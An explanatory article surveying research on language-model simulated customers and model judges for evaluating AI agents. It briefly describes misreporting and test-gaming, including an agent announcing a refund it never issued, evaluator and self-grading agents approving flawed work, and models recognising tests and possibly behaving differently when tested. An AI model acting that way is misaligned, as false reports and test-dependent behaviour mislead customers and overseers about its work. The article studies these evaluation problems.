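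Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated users were more polite than people. The simulated users included a polite expression in 39.2% of messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. The simulated and human conversations had about the same number of turns and average message length, so a developer who checked only length would have missed these differences.

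A simulated user gives an agent the right information in tidy sentences and is never vague or fed up, as real customers can be.

### How often the agent succeeds

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with human customers, according to τ-bench's automatic score. It scored higher when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with one of them. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents. The agent scored lower than it did with people when any of the four specially trained simulators played the customer, which the researchers attribute to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated instructions. An incompetent simulated user can therefore make the agent look worse, and a score that matches the human one doesn't prove that the simulator is realistic.

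Simulated users' politeness may only partly explain the higher scores. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and judged who was responsible. With people, the customer alone caused 62.2% of the failures and the agent alone 24.5%. With simulated users, the customer caused 40.0% and the agent 48.9%. Human participants misunderstood things or followed only part of the instruction. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would conclude that the agent mostly needs to carry out requests more accurately, and might never work on helping confused customers.

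The choice of model for the simulated customer also changes the agent's success rate. Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and four different simulated users. The success rate varied by almost nine points: 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newest of these models may have been trained on τ-bench tasks, which could explain part of the difference. Either way, success rates from different simulated users are not comparable.

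### Errors that cancel out

An average success rate can be nearly right even when the simulation is wrong about every kind of task. Both research groups therefore sorted the tasks by difficulty and computed a calibration error, which adds up the mistakes at each level without letting them cancel:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |simulated success rateᵢ − human success rateᵢ|

Here i is a difficulty level and wᵢ is the share of tasks or conversations at that level. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so each difference counts the same in either direction.

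Suppose a benchmark has 60 moderate tasks and 40 hard ones. On the moderate tasks, the agent succeeds 80% of the time with simulated users and 65% with people. On the hard ones, it succeeds 30% of the time with simulated users and 40% with people. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. But the overall success rate is 0.60 with simulated users and 0.55 with people, a difference of 0.05, because the errors on moderate and hard tasks are in opposite directions and partly cancel. A developer who compared only the overall rates would miss that the simulation makes the moderate tasks look easier than they are and the hard ones look harder.

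Seshadri and colleagues ran the retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and simulated user. They then picked three tasks from each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average on these 18 tasks was 50%. With the American participants, the average was 45.2%, but the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks where every simulated run had failed. It succeeded with only 39.0% on the tasks with a simulated rate of 60%.

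The result for the hardest tasks is partly due to how the researchers selected them. An agent that normally succeeds at a task 20% of the time will still fail five times in a row in about a third of cases. Tasks chosen because the agent failed them five times in a row will therefore tend to go better on the next attempt, even with the same simulated user. This selection effect does not explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%. GPT-4o averaged 67.8% over all the retail tasks, so repeating the simulation would, if anything, be more likely to raise the 60% figure than to lower it. However, each level had only three tasks, so one unusual task could change the result substantially.

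Zhou and colleagues reduced the selection problem by grouping tasks according to the agent's average success across all the simulated users. They also compared their three groups of participants with one another and found a calibration error of 0.081. Most of the 31 simulated users had errors between 0.08 and 0.15, and GPT-4o's was 0.096. So some of the apparent error is ordinary variation between groups of people. This variation may account for most of the error in the better simulated users, but it clearly doesn't for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model with an error of 0.339. Seshadri and colleagues did not compare groups of people in this way, so it is hard to say how much of their 15.1 points comes from the simulation.

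### Which people the simulation fits

A simulated user may represent some customers better than others. The table shows Seshadri and colleagues' results for participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group they recruited in all four countries.

| Participants | Calibration error, in points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
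| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The simulation fit young speakers of Standard American English best and speakers of African American and Indian English worst. The Indian result resembles the worked example above, with a success rate within four points of the simulated 50% but large errors at the separate difficulty levels. The differences in success rates between countries could be due to chance. The researchers do not report a similar test for the calibration errors, so the exact order of the groups means little.

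The dialect difference within the United States is better established. Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of those with African American Vernacular English speakers. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The gap in success remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 participants in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

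A developer who tested a shopping agent only on simulated users would miss this difference. Human proxies can miss similar differences, but a company can at least ask the proxies which customers they talk to. It is much harder to find out whose writing style a language model has learned.

Telling the model whom to imitate gave mixed results. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated user an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, the calibration error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points. A Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi raised the error for Kenyans by 8.6 points. Asking the simulated user to be less polite brought it closer to speakers of African American Vernacular English and further from speakers of Standard American English.

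### What customers think of the service

Developers sometimes also ask simulated users for their opinions of the agent's work. Zhou and colleagues had language models fill in the same survey as the human participants, about the same conversations. They examined GPT-5.1's answers most closely because its agreement with people was about average. It overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%. It was also more willing than people to use the agent again. It was slightly stricter than people only about whether the task had succeeded. Such generous ratings would hide the faults that make people give up on a service even though it works.

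The participants' answers also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic score. The program gave a 0 to about 180 of the 495 conversations, but participants considered 70.6% of those successful. Dana Okafor, the invented customer with the desk lamp, can illustrate several possible causes of this disagreement. In her instruction, she wants her refund on her credit card and wants to know the amount.

- A participant playing Dana might accept a gift card instead and be perfectly content. The program would record a failure, because the refund went to the wrong place.
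- A participant might forget to ask about the amount. If the agent never mentions "38.50", it scores 0, but the participant has no reason to feel that anything is missing.
- The agent might announce a refund that it never issued. The participant cannot see the database and would report a success.

In the first case the program is too strict, in the second the participant makes a mistake, and in the third the program is right. Zhou and colleagues do not say how common each case was. Earlier audits found faults in the benchmark's targets, which may also have contributed. Seshadri and colleagues traced a high share of failures to the customer, which suggests that mistakes like the second were common. These results therefore do not show that the agent did 70.6% of the failed tasks correctly.

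Participants also said that the agent had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the conversations that the program scored as successes. Company rules explain some of these disagreements. If an airline does not allow a certain ticket to be cancelled, the agent gets a score of 1 for refusing, but the customer answers that the task was not completed. Of the conversations in which participants said that the agent refused and clearly explained that this was company policy, 81% had a score of 1.

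The automatic score measures whether the company's records ended up as planned. Across all participants, people reported success in about 71% of the conversations that scored 0 and 67% of those that scored 1, and they rated efficiency, smoothness and overall quality nearly the same in both groups. The score is therefore almost useless for judging whether a customer was satisfied, and a customer's satisfaction is poor evidence that the records are right.

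### A single index of realism

To compare simulated users, Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. It is the plain average of six scores: one for each of the four kinds of behavior, one for agreement with people's ratings, and one for calibration, calculated as 100 × (1 − calibration error).

The behavior scores use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, a measure of how close two numbers are in proportion to their size. If M is the simulated users' figure and H the human one, the score is

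100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Two equal figures would score 100. The score for each kind of behavior is the average of the scores for several such features.

When the researchers scored the groups of participants against each other in the same way, the index was 92.7. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Most models did worst on communication style, where the highest score for any model was 60.8, compared with 87.4 between groups of people.

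More capable models did not generally simulate customers more realistically. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while its much stronger successor Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. OpenAI's models were an exception, mostly improving with each generation. The newest models in the comparison date from early 2026. Stronger ones have come out since, but these results give little reason to assume they play customers better.

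The index can mislead if a developer only needs one of the things it measures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration error was 0.081, the same as between groups of people, but it talked so unlike a person that its index was only 60.3. GPT-5.1 had one of the highest indexes, 73.5, but its calibration error was 0.172. A developer who wants to predict an agent's success rate would do better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The index also compares simulated users with people as a group, so a model could score well even if it played many individual customers wrongly.

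The researchers also tried to close the gap with better instructions. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, and push back or show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people on the same tasks. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% among people, and expressions of emotion became rarer instead of more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The experiment tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt may well exist, but it does show that listing human traits is not enough to produce a humanlike mixture of them.

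Even under the new instructions, 73% of GPT-5-mini's messages contained a dash, compared with 1.7% of people's. An agent might use such signs to recognize that its customer is a model and that it is probably being tested. Models are good at recognizing other kinds of tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Those tests were exam questions, coding tasks and checks for misbehavior, and the model relied mostly on obvious signs in their format. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that results may not carry over to real use if a model recognizes a test and changes its behavior as a result. The evidence that models do this is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation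 Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which changing a model's awareness of being tested altered its behavior, in different directions for different models, and another in which it had little or no effect on the answers. This work doesn't show that agents treat simulated customers differently from real ones, but it makes the possibility worth testing.

### Shopping with a digital twin

The τ-bench studies compare groups of people with simulated users. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can stand in for one particular customer, which is harder. Forty people answered a long survey about their background, shopping habits and personality, then used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, for two tasks each, such as choosing an office chair and a hiking jacket. The researchers turned each person's survey answers into a persona for a "digital twin",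 a copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that used a web browser to do the same tasks.

The twins matched their humans well on whether to buy something, with an F1 score of 0.9 (1 means every prediction was right), but all the participants chose a product, so a program that always bought something would have done at least as well. A twin and its human picked the same product in only one out of 80 cases (1.3%). This is less bad than it sounds, because Amazon sells a great many chairs and the same person might choose differently on another day. The researchers did not ask anyone to shop twice, so there is no figure for how often people would repeat their own choices.

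The twins exchanged about as many messages with Rufus as people did, but they clicked on more of the recommended products and asked far more of the questions that Rufus suggested. When the researchers compared the order of each twin's actions with that of its human counterpart, the similarity was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The twins' choices also varied less, with 45% being duplicates, compared with 23% among the participants. A company that used such twins to predict demand would underestimate how much its customers' tastes vary.

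The twins rarely complained and mostly praised Rufus for being efficient and well organized. Among the human participants, one was annoyed that Rufus got their gender wrong and showed them the wrong clothes, and others missed being able to see many products at once. The twins' numerical ratings were similar to people's on most questions, though the twins were less satisfied with the products they had picked. The ratings alone would therefore not have revealed that the twins' feedback lacked specific complaints a developer could act on.

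### Interviewing a chatbot about requirements

In τ-bench and the Rufus experiment, the customer uses a finished service. Customers in iterative work also have to explain what they want built. Binkhonain and Alharbi (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education*, studied this with 69 software engineering students who practiced interviewing a customer about a planned app. The app would help parents consult specialists about their children's development and behavior. Either a faculty member from the College of Education or a chatbot played the customer. The chatbot looked up its answers in a description of about 700 words and said it didn't know when the description had no answer.

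This comparison was between a model proxy and a human proxy doing the same job, so it cannot show how a chatbot differs from a parent who needs the app.

In the first experiment, in late 2023, 50 undergraduates each met a customer played by either a person or a chatbot. They rated the human players more realistic (4.45 out of 5, against 3.71 for the chatbot) and more engaging. Simple follow-up questions could also confuse the chatbot, which was built on GPT-3. When one student asked how the app would divide a payment, the chatbot replied that 50% went to the specialist. Asked about the other 50%, it replied that this went to the specialist too. It took a third question for the chatbot to answer that the other half went to the team running the app.

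For the second experiment, in 2025, the researchers used GPT-4 and gave the chatbot a memory of the conversation. Nineteen master's students interviewed both kinds of customer, and their ratings of the two no longer differed significantly. Two instructors then graded the students' questions and feature lists without knowing which customer each set came from. Questions from the chatbot interviews averaged 2.52 on a five-point scale of interviewing mistakes, where lower is better, against 3.63 for the other interviews. Feature lists from the chatbot interviews averaged 3.75 out of 5, against 2.62.

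The chatbot may have had this advantage partly because its interviews were in writing, so students could reread and discuss its answers before asking the next question. The interviews with faculty members were spoken. The chatbot also gave everyone the same answers, while the human players were sometimes inconsistent and noticed that the system grew as students asked about it. A customer whose wishes keep expanding makes students' lists look incomplete in a graded exercise, but discovering those wishes is one of the main reasons to talk to a customer in a real project. The experiment suggests that a model can be a better source than a human proxy when the requirements already exist in a document, but it did not test requirements that nobody has thought of yet.

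### Playing a customer and being one

The participants in the τ-bench studies were people playing customers from a written instruction, with no real lamp to return or flight to catch. This could distort the comparison with simulated users in either direction. A real customer knows which lamp is broken and is unlikely to forget that they want a refund. Some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues attributed to the customer may therefore come from misreading the instruction, and the agent might do better with real customers than with the participants. But customers who could lose their own money also have more reason to argue, lose patience or call back the next day. The instruction also fixed the participants' goals in advance, so they had little more opportunity than a simulated user to discover a need during the conversation. The Rufus shoppers could follow their own tastes, but they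 only had to put the product in a cart, not buy it.

The tasks in Seshadri and colleagues' study were also short, with conversations averaging about 15 turns. For *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected real sessions in which people worked with agents on websites, games and other products. In their set of longer projects, the typical user sent 26 messages, and about a tenth of users sent 65 or more. If a simulated customer lets a mistake pass in a short chat about a refund, the mistake spoils one task, but in a long project the agent may build many other things on it before anyone objects.

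## How simulated users are tested and improved

A simulated user can write like a real customer and still misjudge whether the work is good enough. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues describe a simulated user who asked for a YouTube channel package, including a logo and a banner. One agent made both image files. Another made no files and supplied prompts for the user to paste into a free image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

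Many tests of simulated users would miss this because they measure how the conversation reads. In *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for building and testing simulated users, two graduate students rated conversations on a three-point scale for human-likeness, coherence and consistency with the user's goal. A simulated user who politely accepted an empty folder could score well on all three.

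### Planting faults on purpose

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues checked whether existing tests detect bad simulated users. For each of their recorded sessions between a real person and an agent, a language model wrote a profile covering the user's goal, requirements and writing style, and when they would stop. A simulated user with this profile then replayed the session with a new agent, starting from the real user's first message.

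The researchers compared each normal replay with one in which they had planted a fault in the simulated user. If a quality metric works, the faulty replay should score lower. They tested four earlier suites of metrics on ten faults and counted a fault as caught if at least one metric in the suite dropped reliably. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six faults, VISTA caught five, and Sim2Real, the behavioral part of the User-Sim Index, caught none.

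| Planted fault | What the simulated user does | Earlier suites that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Favoritism | Excuses one agent's errors and praises it more warmly | None |
| Carried-over grudge | Stays dissatisfied because the original agent did badly | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Approving broken work | Accepts work with errors or missing parts | SimulatorArena |
| Stopping early | Sends at most about half as many messages as the real user | SWE-Together |
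| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Changed goal | Asks for a similar but different product | VISTA |
| Lost requirements | Works from a profile with no list of hard requirements | SWE-Together |
| Changed persona | Writes in a contrasting style | SimulatorArena, SWE-Together |
| Co-debugging | Diagnoses problems and proposes fixes | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
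| Changed language | Switches language after the first message | SimulatorArena, VISTA |

The overall scores of SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together usually rose when the simulated user accepted broken work. The normal replay scored higher overall in only 34% of pairs for SimulatorArena, 37% for VISTA and 29% for SWE-Together, counting ties as half. In SimulatorArena, only the rating of writing style detected the approval of broken work.

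SWE-Together treats a user's corrections as a sign that the agent did badly. This makes sense for grading agents, but using the same count to grade simulated users rewards those that accept everything and correct nothing. The count's poor result here is therefore partly a reason not to judge a simulated user by its agent's score.

Human readers did little better. Two raters who tried to pick the faulty replay from each pair scored 56%, with half credit for "unsure". They scored 66% when the fault was approving broken work and 53% when it was favoritism. But they scored only 68% when the simulated user had switched languages, which should be obvious, so they may not have understood what counted as a fault.

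### Rankings, groups and individuals

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own suite, which tests whether simulated users rank agents as real users would, whether their behavior as a group resembles that of real users, and whether each one matches the person it represents.

For the ranking, a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labels each message after the first by whether the user accepts the work, extends the task, corrects the agent, redirects it or rejects the work. The end of a session counts as a stop. Each agent then gets a satisfaction score:

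satisfaction = (accepts + stops − corrections − rejections) / all labeled reactions, including stops

If an agent's sessions contain 30 reactions, made up of 10 accepts, 5 stops, 6 corrections, 1 rejection and 8 extensions, its score is (10 + 5 − 6 − 1) / 30, or about 0.27. The formula counts every stop in the agent's favor, so a customer who gives up in frustration raises the score as much as one who leaves satisfied.

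The group level compares what simulated and real users do in their messages, how long and varied the messages are, how much of the information comes from the user, and how users react to errors. The metric for reactions starts with the difference that an error makes:

Δ = P(negative reply after an error) − P(negative reply otherwise)

The score is 100 × (1 − |Δ for simulated users − Δ for real users| / 2). For example, if real users reply negatively to 70% of errors and 40% of other turns, Δ is 0.30. If simulated users reply negatively to 45% of errors and 40% of other turns, Δ is 0.05. These simulated users reply negatively to errors only slightly more often than to other turns, but they still score 87.5 out of 100.

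This metric also detects errors from technical signs such as crash messages, so it would miss the agent's failure to make a banner. When the researchers told simulated users to approve broken work, those users scored better on the metric than the normal ones in about 88% of random samples. A simpler metric detected the fault by comparing how often users report bugs, ask for changes or tell the agent to go ahead.

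At the individual level, model judges compare each replay with the original session. They check whether the simulated user kept the same goal, requirements and writing style. They also list the standards the real user applied to the work and calculate how often the simulated user applied those standards when they were relevant.

The suite caught all ten faults, but this is less impressive because the same researchers designed both the suite and the faults, and organized both around the same three levels. A caught fault also means only that an average dropped. In individual pairs, the suite's best metric scored the normal replay above the one where broken work was approved 63% of the time, and above the front-loaded one 53% of the time.

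In practice, a developer is more likely to have a batch in which some simulated users are faulty, with no clean copy for comparison. To imitate this, the researchers replaced part of each group of replays with faulty ones. They evaluated each metric by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen clean group scores higher than a randomly chosen contaminated one, where 0.5 is chance. The best group-level metric reached 1.00 when every replay in a group approved broken work, but none exceeded 0.49 when between 10% and 50% did. Favoritism was easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.84 when half of the favored agents' replays were faulty, but only 0.55 when a tenth were.

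The suite's metrics were also poor at separating individual faulty conversations from normal ones. The test pooled five faults that affect individual fidelity, such as a changed goal or persona. At a cutoff that let through only 5% of the faulty replays, the best metric kept 10% of the normal ones.

Another problem with comparing groups is that one fault can improve the score for resemblance by offsetting another. The normal simulated users sent more messages than real people, so stopping their sessions early made them look more realistic.

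### No simulated user is best at everything

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used the suite to compare six simulated users on 351 real sessions. Three used the researchers' own profile-based design, each with a different language model. The other three were SimulatorArena's simulated user, τ²-bench's simulated user, and MIMESIS-9B, a small model that Phan, Huynh and colleagues trained specifically to play users (*MIMESIS*, 2026). The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on the three levels.

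| Simulated user | Agent ranking | Group behavior | Individual fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

None of the six simulated users led at every level. SimulatorArena's ranked the agents best, although two others imitated individual users much better. The ranking score partly reflects Kendall's τ, which is the share of agent pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. SimulatorArena's simulated user scored 0.67, which means it put about 30 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents in the right order. The version with Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.44, or about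 26 pairs. A developer who only wants to know which agent is better might therefore choose a different simulated user from a developer who needs a stand-in for a particular customer.

The reference ranking also depends on a model, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled the reactions of both the simulated users and the real users behind that ranking. If it labels sarcasm as acceptance, it can do so in both sets of reactions, which would make the agreement look better than it is. The simulated user with the highest overall score was built on a model from the same family as the judge, and the comparison does not show whether that helped.

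### Writing better instructions

Telling a simulated user to behave more like a person, the simplest way to try to improve it, can make it worse. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote such a prompt for GPT-5-mini, its User-Sim Index fell. Its score for reactions to mistakes, which the prompt was specifically meant to improve, dropped from 73.6 to 50.1.

One reason may be that models exaggerate the characters they are told to play. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *RealUserSim* that a simulated user given an instruction such as "you are an angry customer" may overdo the part and even add stage directions like "sniffling". They call this directive amplification, and its effect varies a lot between models. When they removed the character instructions from τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent throughout, the agent's success rate rose from 60.5% to 77.2% with GPT-4o as the customer,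 but only from 49.1% to 50.9% with GPT-5-mini.

Better wording could reduce the overacting, but whoever writes the prompt still has to know the customer. An instruction to be impatient does not specify which delays this customer would tolerate and which would make them cancel the project.

### Borrowing habits from real people

Zhu and colleagues replaced invented personalities with 7,275 profiles of people in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each profile contains a demographic summary and up to 15 instructions for the simulated user, with examples from the person's messages. One instruction is to write "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, with an example of how the person did it. Instructions alone can lead to caricature, so the examples show how pronounced each habit should be.

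To test the profiles, the researchers had GPT-4o replay 600 WildChat conversations with and without them. A GPT-4o judge decided whether each replay matched the real user in personality, writing style, technical knowledge, information sharing and pacing. The profiles raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without profiles, while the average for the other four traits rose from about 7% to 33%. Writing style had the lowest match rate with profiles, at 26.2%, and GPT-4o had difficulty writing messily even when told to.

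These results may be somewhat inflated. The researchers removed examples that came from the conversation under test, but they kept the commands. For 530 of the 600 conversations, the profile was based at least partly on the conversation the simulated user had to reproduce.

When Zhu and colleagues gave random profiles to the simulated customers in τ-bench, the agent's average success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks, compared with customers who had no profile. Depending on the model that played the customer, the change ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3. They call this a realistic stress test, but the comparison included no human customers to check the lower scores against.

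*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) acknowledges that its profiles describe how people communicate, not what they know about a subject. It also notes that randomly chosen WildChat profiles represent an outside population rather than the particular user under evaluation. A shop that uses one of these profiles therefore gets a simulated customer who writes like a real person, but not necessarily like one of its own customers.

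### Training on the user's side of the conversation

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained UserLM to write the human's messages in a conversation, whereas most chatbots learn to write the assistant's replies. For each of 343,951 WildChat conversations, GPT-4o summarized in general terms what the user wanted. UserLM learned to predict the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to predict when the user would leave. The researchers kept the summaries vague because a model given every detail tends to repeat the details word for word.

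Naous and colleagues used perplexity to measure how well their model predicted real users' messages. A perplexity of 7 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among seven equally likely words or word fragments. On a separate collection of conversations, the larger version, UserLM-8b, had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for an assistant model of the same size. Its opening messages were also about as varied as real people's, while GPT-4o's were more repetitive. They also found that better assistants tended to make worse simulated users, and that training a simulated user worked better when it started from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

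When GPT-4o helped simulated users with coding and math problems, its success rate was 74.6% with another copy of GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to UserLM-8b's more realistic messages. But UserLM-8b did badly as a customer in τ-bench, which gives simulated users longer and more exact instructions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave it a User-Sim Index of 62.0, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A model that has learned to sound like users in general may still fail to follow detailed instructions for playing one customer.

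MIMESIS adds information about what users were thinking. Phan and colleagues first trained it on human messages, then on conversations in which people had reported why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. The model learned to write a private thought before each message. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train it in 13 kinds of realistic behavior, such as judging the work by criteria it had not mentioned, gradually asking for more and refusing to answer clarifying questions.

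On RealUserSim's matching test, MIMESIS-9B scored 94.0 and Claude Opus 5, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, scored 80.6. Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 63.6% of real τ-bench users. Its success rate was between 82.4% and 84.4% when three leading general-purpose models played the customer, and within 10.3 points of the human figure with every specially trained simulated user. However, Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2, an older agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that number, some of the gap between real and simulated users comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent, and its success rate with a realistic simulated user should not be 63.6%.

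These results are hard to reconcile with MIMESIS-9B's last place in the comparison of six simulated users. This may be partly because MIMESIS-9B received only a goal and the agent's messages in that comparison, while the profile-based design also lets the simulated user see evidence of the work itself. A model can learn from training that customers often have unstated criteria, but not what a particular customer's criteria are.

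In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) train an assistant with a simulated user and suggest judging the simulation by how well the assistant then works with real people. This avoids having to decide which human traits matter, but it takes far more work than comparing transcripts.

### Reacting to a bad agent

Developers often use simulated users to test agents that behave differently from the ones in the simulated users' training data. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated users can cope with such unfamiliar agents. They collected over 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each request to a good agent or a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords and had a degraded search tool, and didn't tell participants about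 this. Afterward, participants reported how satisfied or frustrated they had been at each turn.

The researchers then built simulated users with data from the good agent only and had them shop with the bad one. If the simulated users had learned how people react, they should have become frustrated, as the human shoppers did. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a blog post on *ConvApparel*, report that a simulated user with only written instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient. Two others adapted much better, showing more frustration and rejecting more recommendations. One looked up similar human conversations at each turn, and the other was a Gemini model trained on the transcripts.

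A separate program trained to tell human conversations from simulated ones still identified nearly all the simulated ones, partly by their flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking. The simulated users nevertheless reacted to bad service in roughly the right way. But the bad agent was obviously confusing, so a customer could be annoyed by it without checking anything. An agent that confidently announces a refund it never issued is a harder test. The data also describe shoppers in general, so they can't supply a particular shopper's taste or budget.

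### Standing in for one person

Of these methods, the profile that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues extract from a customer's own session comes closest to replacing that particular customer. It contains the person's real goal and requirements, but the simulated user does not always stick to them. In one replay, the profile called for a payment card image in 8K resolution. The agent delivered a much smaller image, and the simulated user detected the difference but approved the image as good enough for WhatsApp. The real user had repeatedly asked for 8K and never made that concession.

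A simulated user can also be too competent. A gamer with no coding background complained to the agent that his app was "just like not updating". His simulated version identified the programming mistake and told the agent which calls to fix. Across all sessions, simulated users based on GPT-5.6 Terra included code in their messages about 3.5 times as often as the real users. Similarly, support and sales staff make poor substitutes for users because they know the workarounds.

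The simulated user's profile may be wrong. One user had asked for accurate speech software that could run on an ordinary processor, and the agent had picked two specific programs. The language model that wrote the profile listed both programs as the user's requirements. In a replay, the simulated customer could then reject a better program because the previous agent had chosen a different one.

Even an accurate profile covers only decisions the customer has already made. In another session, a beginner asked the agent for YouTube channel ideas and chose alternate history from its suggestions. In the replay, a different agent made different suggestions, and the simulated user chose internet mysteries. The suite's judge marked the choice as a major departure from the user's goal, while the metrics from VISTA and SWE-Together gave full credit. It isn't clear which assessment is right, because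 nobody asked the real user to choose from the second list.

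## How a model judge accepts work, and what it misses

Developers often use a model judge's verdict to decide whether to release a program to its users or have an agent try again. The judge usually also explains its verdict, which provides some of the correction a customer would give.

### From criteria to verdict

A developer or another model first writes a rubric of acceptance criteria. The judge examines evidence about the work and scores the work on each criterion. A threshold, such as a minimum score on every criterion, determines whether the work passes. If the work fails, the judge explains why, and the agent uses this feedback in its next attempt.

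Anthropic offers such a pipeline as a service to developers. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the developer writes a rubric, and a separate grader checks the agent's work against it. The grader has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), so the agent's reasoning cannot sway it. It reports which criteria the work met and which it did not, and the agent tries again. Anthropic's *Outcomes* justifies this by arguing that most of what people say when they review an agent's work is "feedback you could have written down before the agent started". Agile methods assume that customers discover some requirements only by seeing the product.

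The judge's verdict depends heavily on the evidence it receives. If an agent announces a refund that it never issued, a judge that reads only the agent's messages finds nothing wrong. A judge that also reads the tool calls can notice that the refund call is missing, and one with access to the database can look up the order. With software, a judge can read a description of the program, read the code or use the running product. Better evidence takes more time and money to examine, and the judge must be able to operate whatever it inspects.

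### A planner, a builder and an evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a larger pipeline that builds whole applications with three agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude models.

The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It is instructed to be ambitious about features but to leave out technical details, because mistakes there would carry over into everything built on them. The builder then works in sprints, one feature at a time. Before each sprint, it proposes what it will build and how to verify the result. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two agents exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract" that defines when the work is done.

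When the builder finishes a sprint, the evaluator opens the running application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. It also tests the database and the program's internal interfaces. It then grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the builder gets a detailed list of faults.

In one test, Rajasekaran asked for a program for making retro video games. The planner expanded this one-sentence request into 16 features over ten sprints, and the contract for the level editor sprint had 27 criteria. A single agent given the same request produced a program that looked fine at first, but the characters in the finished game did not respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a playable game but cost over 20 times as much to run. The test included only one run of each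 version and cannot separate the evaluator's contribution from the planner's.

In early runs, the evaluator identified real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work anyway. It also tended to test superficially and miss subtler bugs. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions to prevent them. Even after this tuning, the evaluator missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features that it had not tested thoroughly.

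A separate evaluator was still worth having. Agents that graded their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when it was obviously mediocre. The separate evaluator was lenient too, but making it skeptical was much easier than making the builder self-critical.

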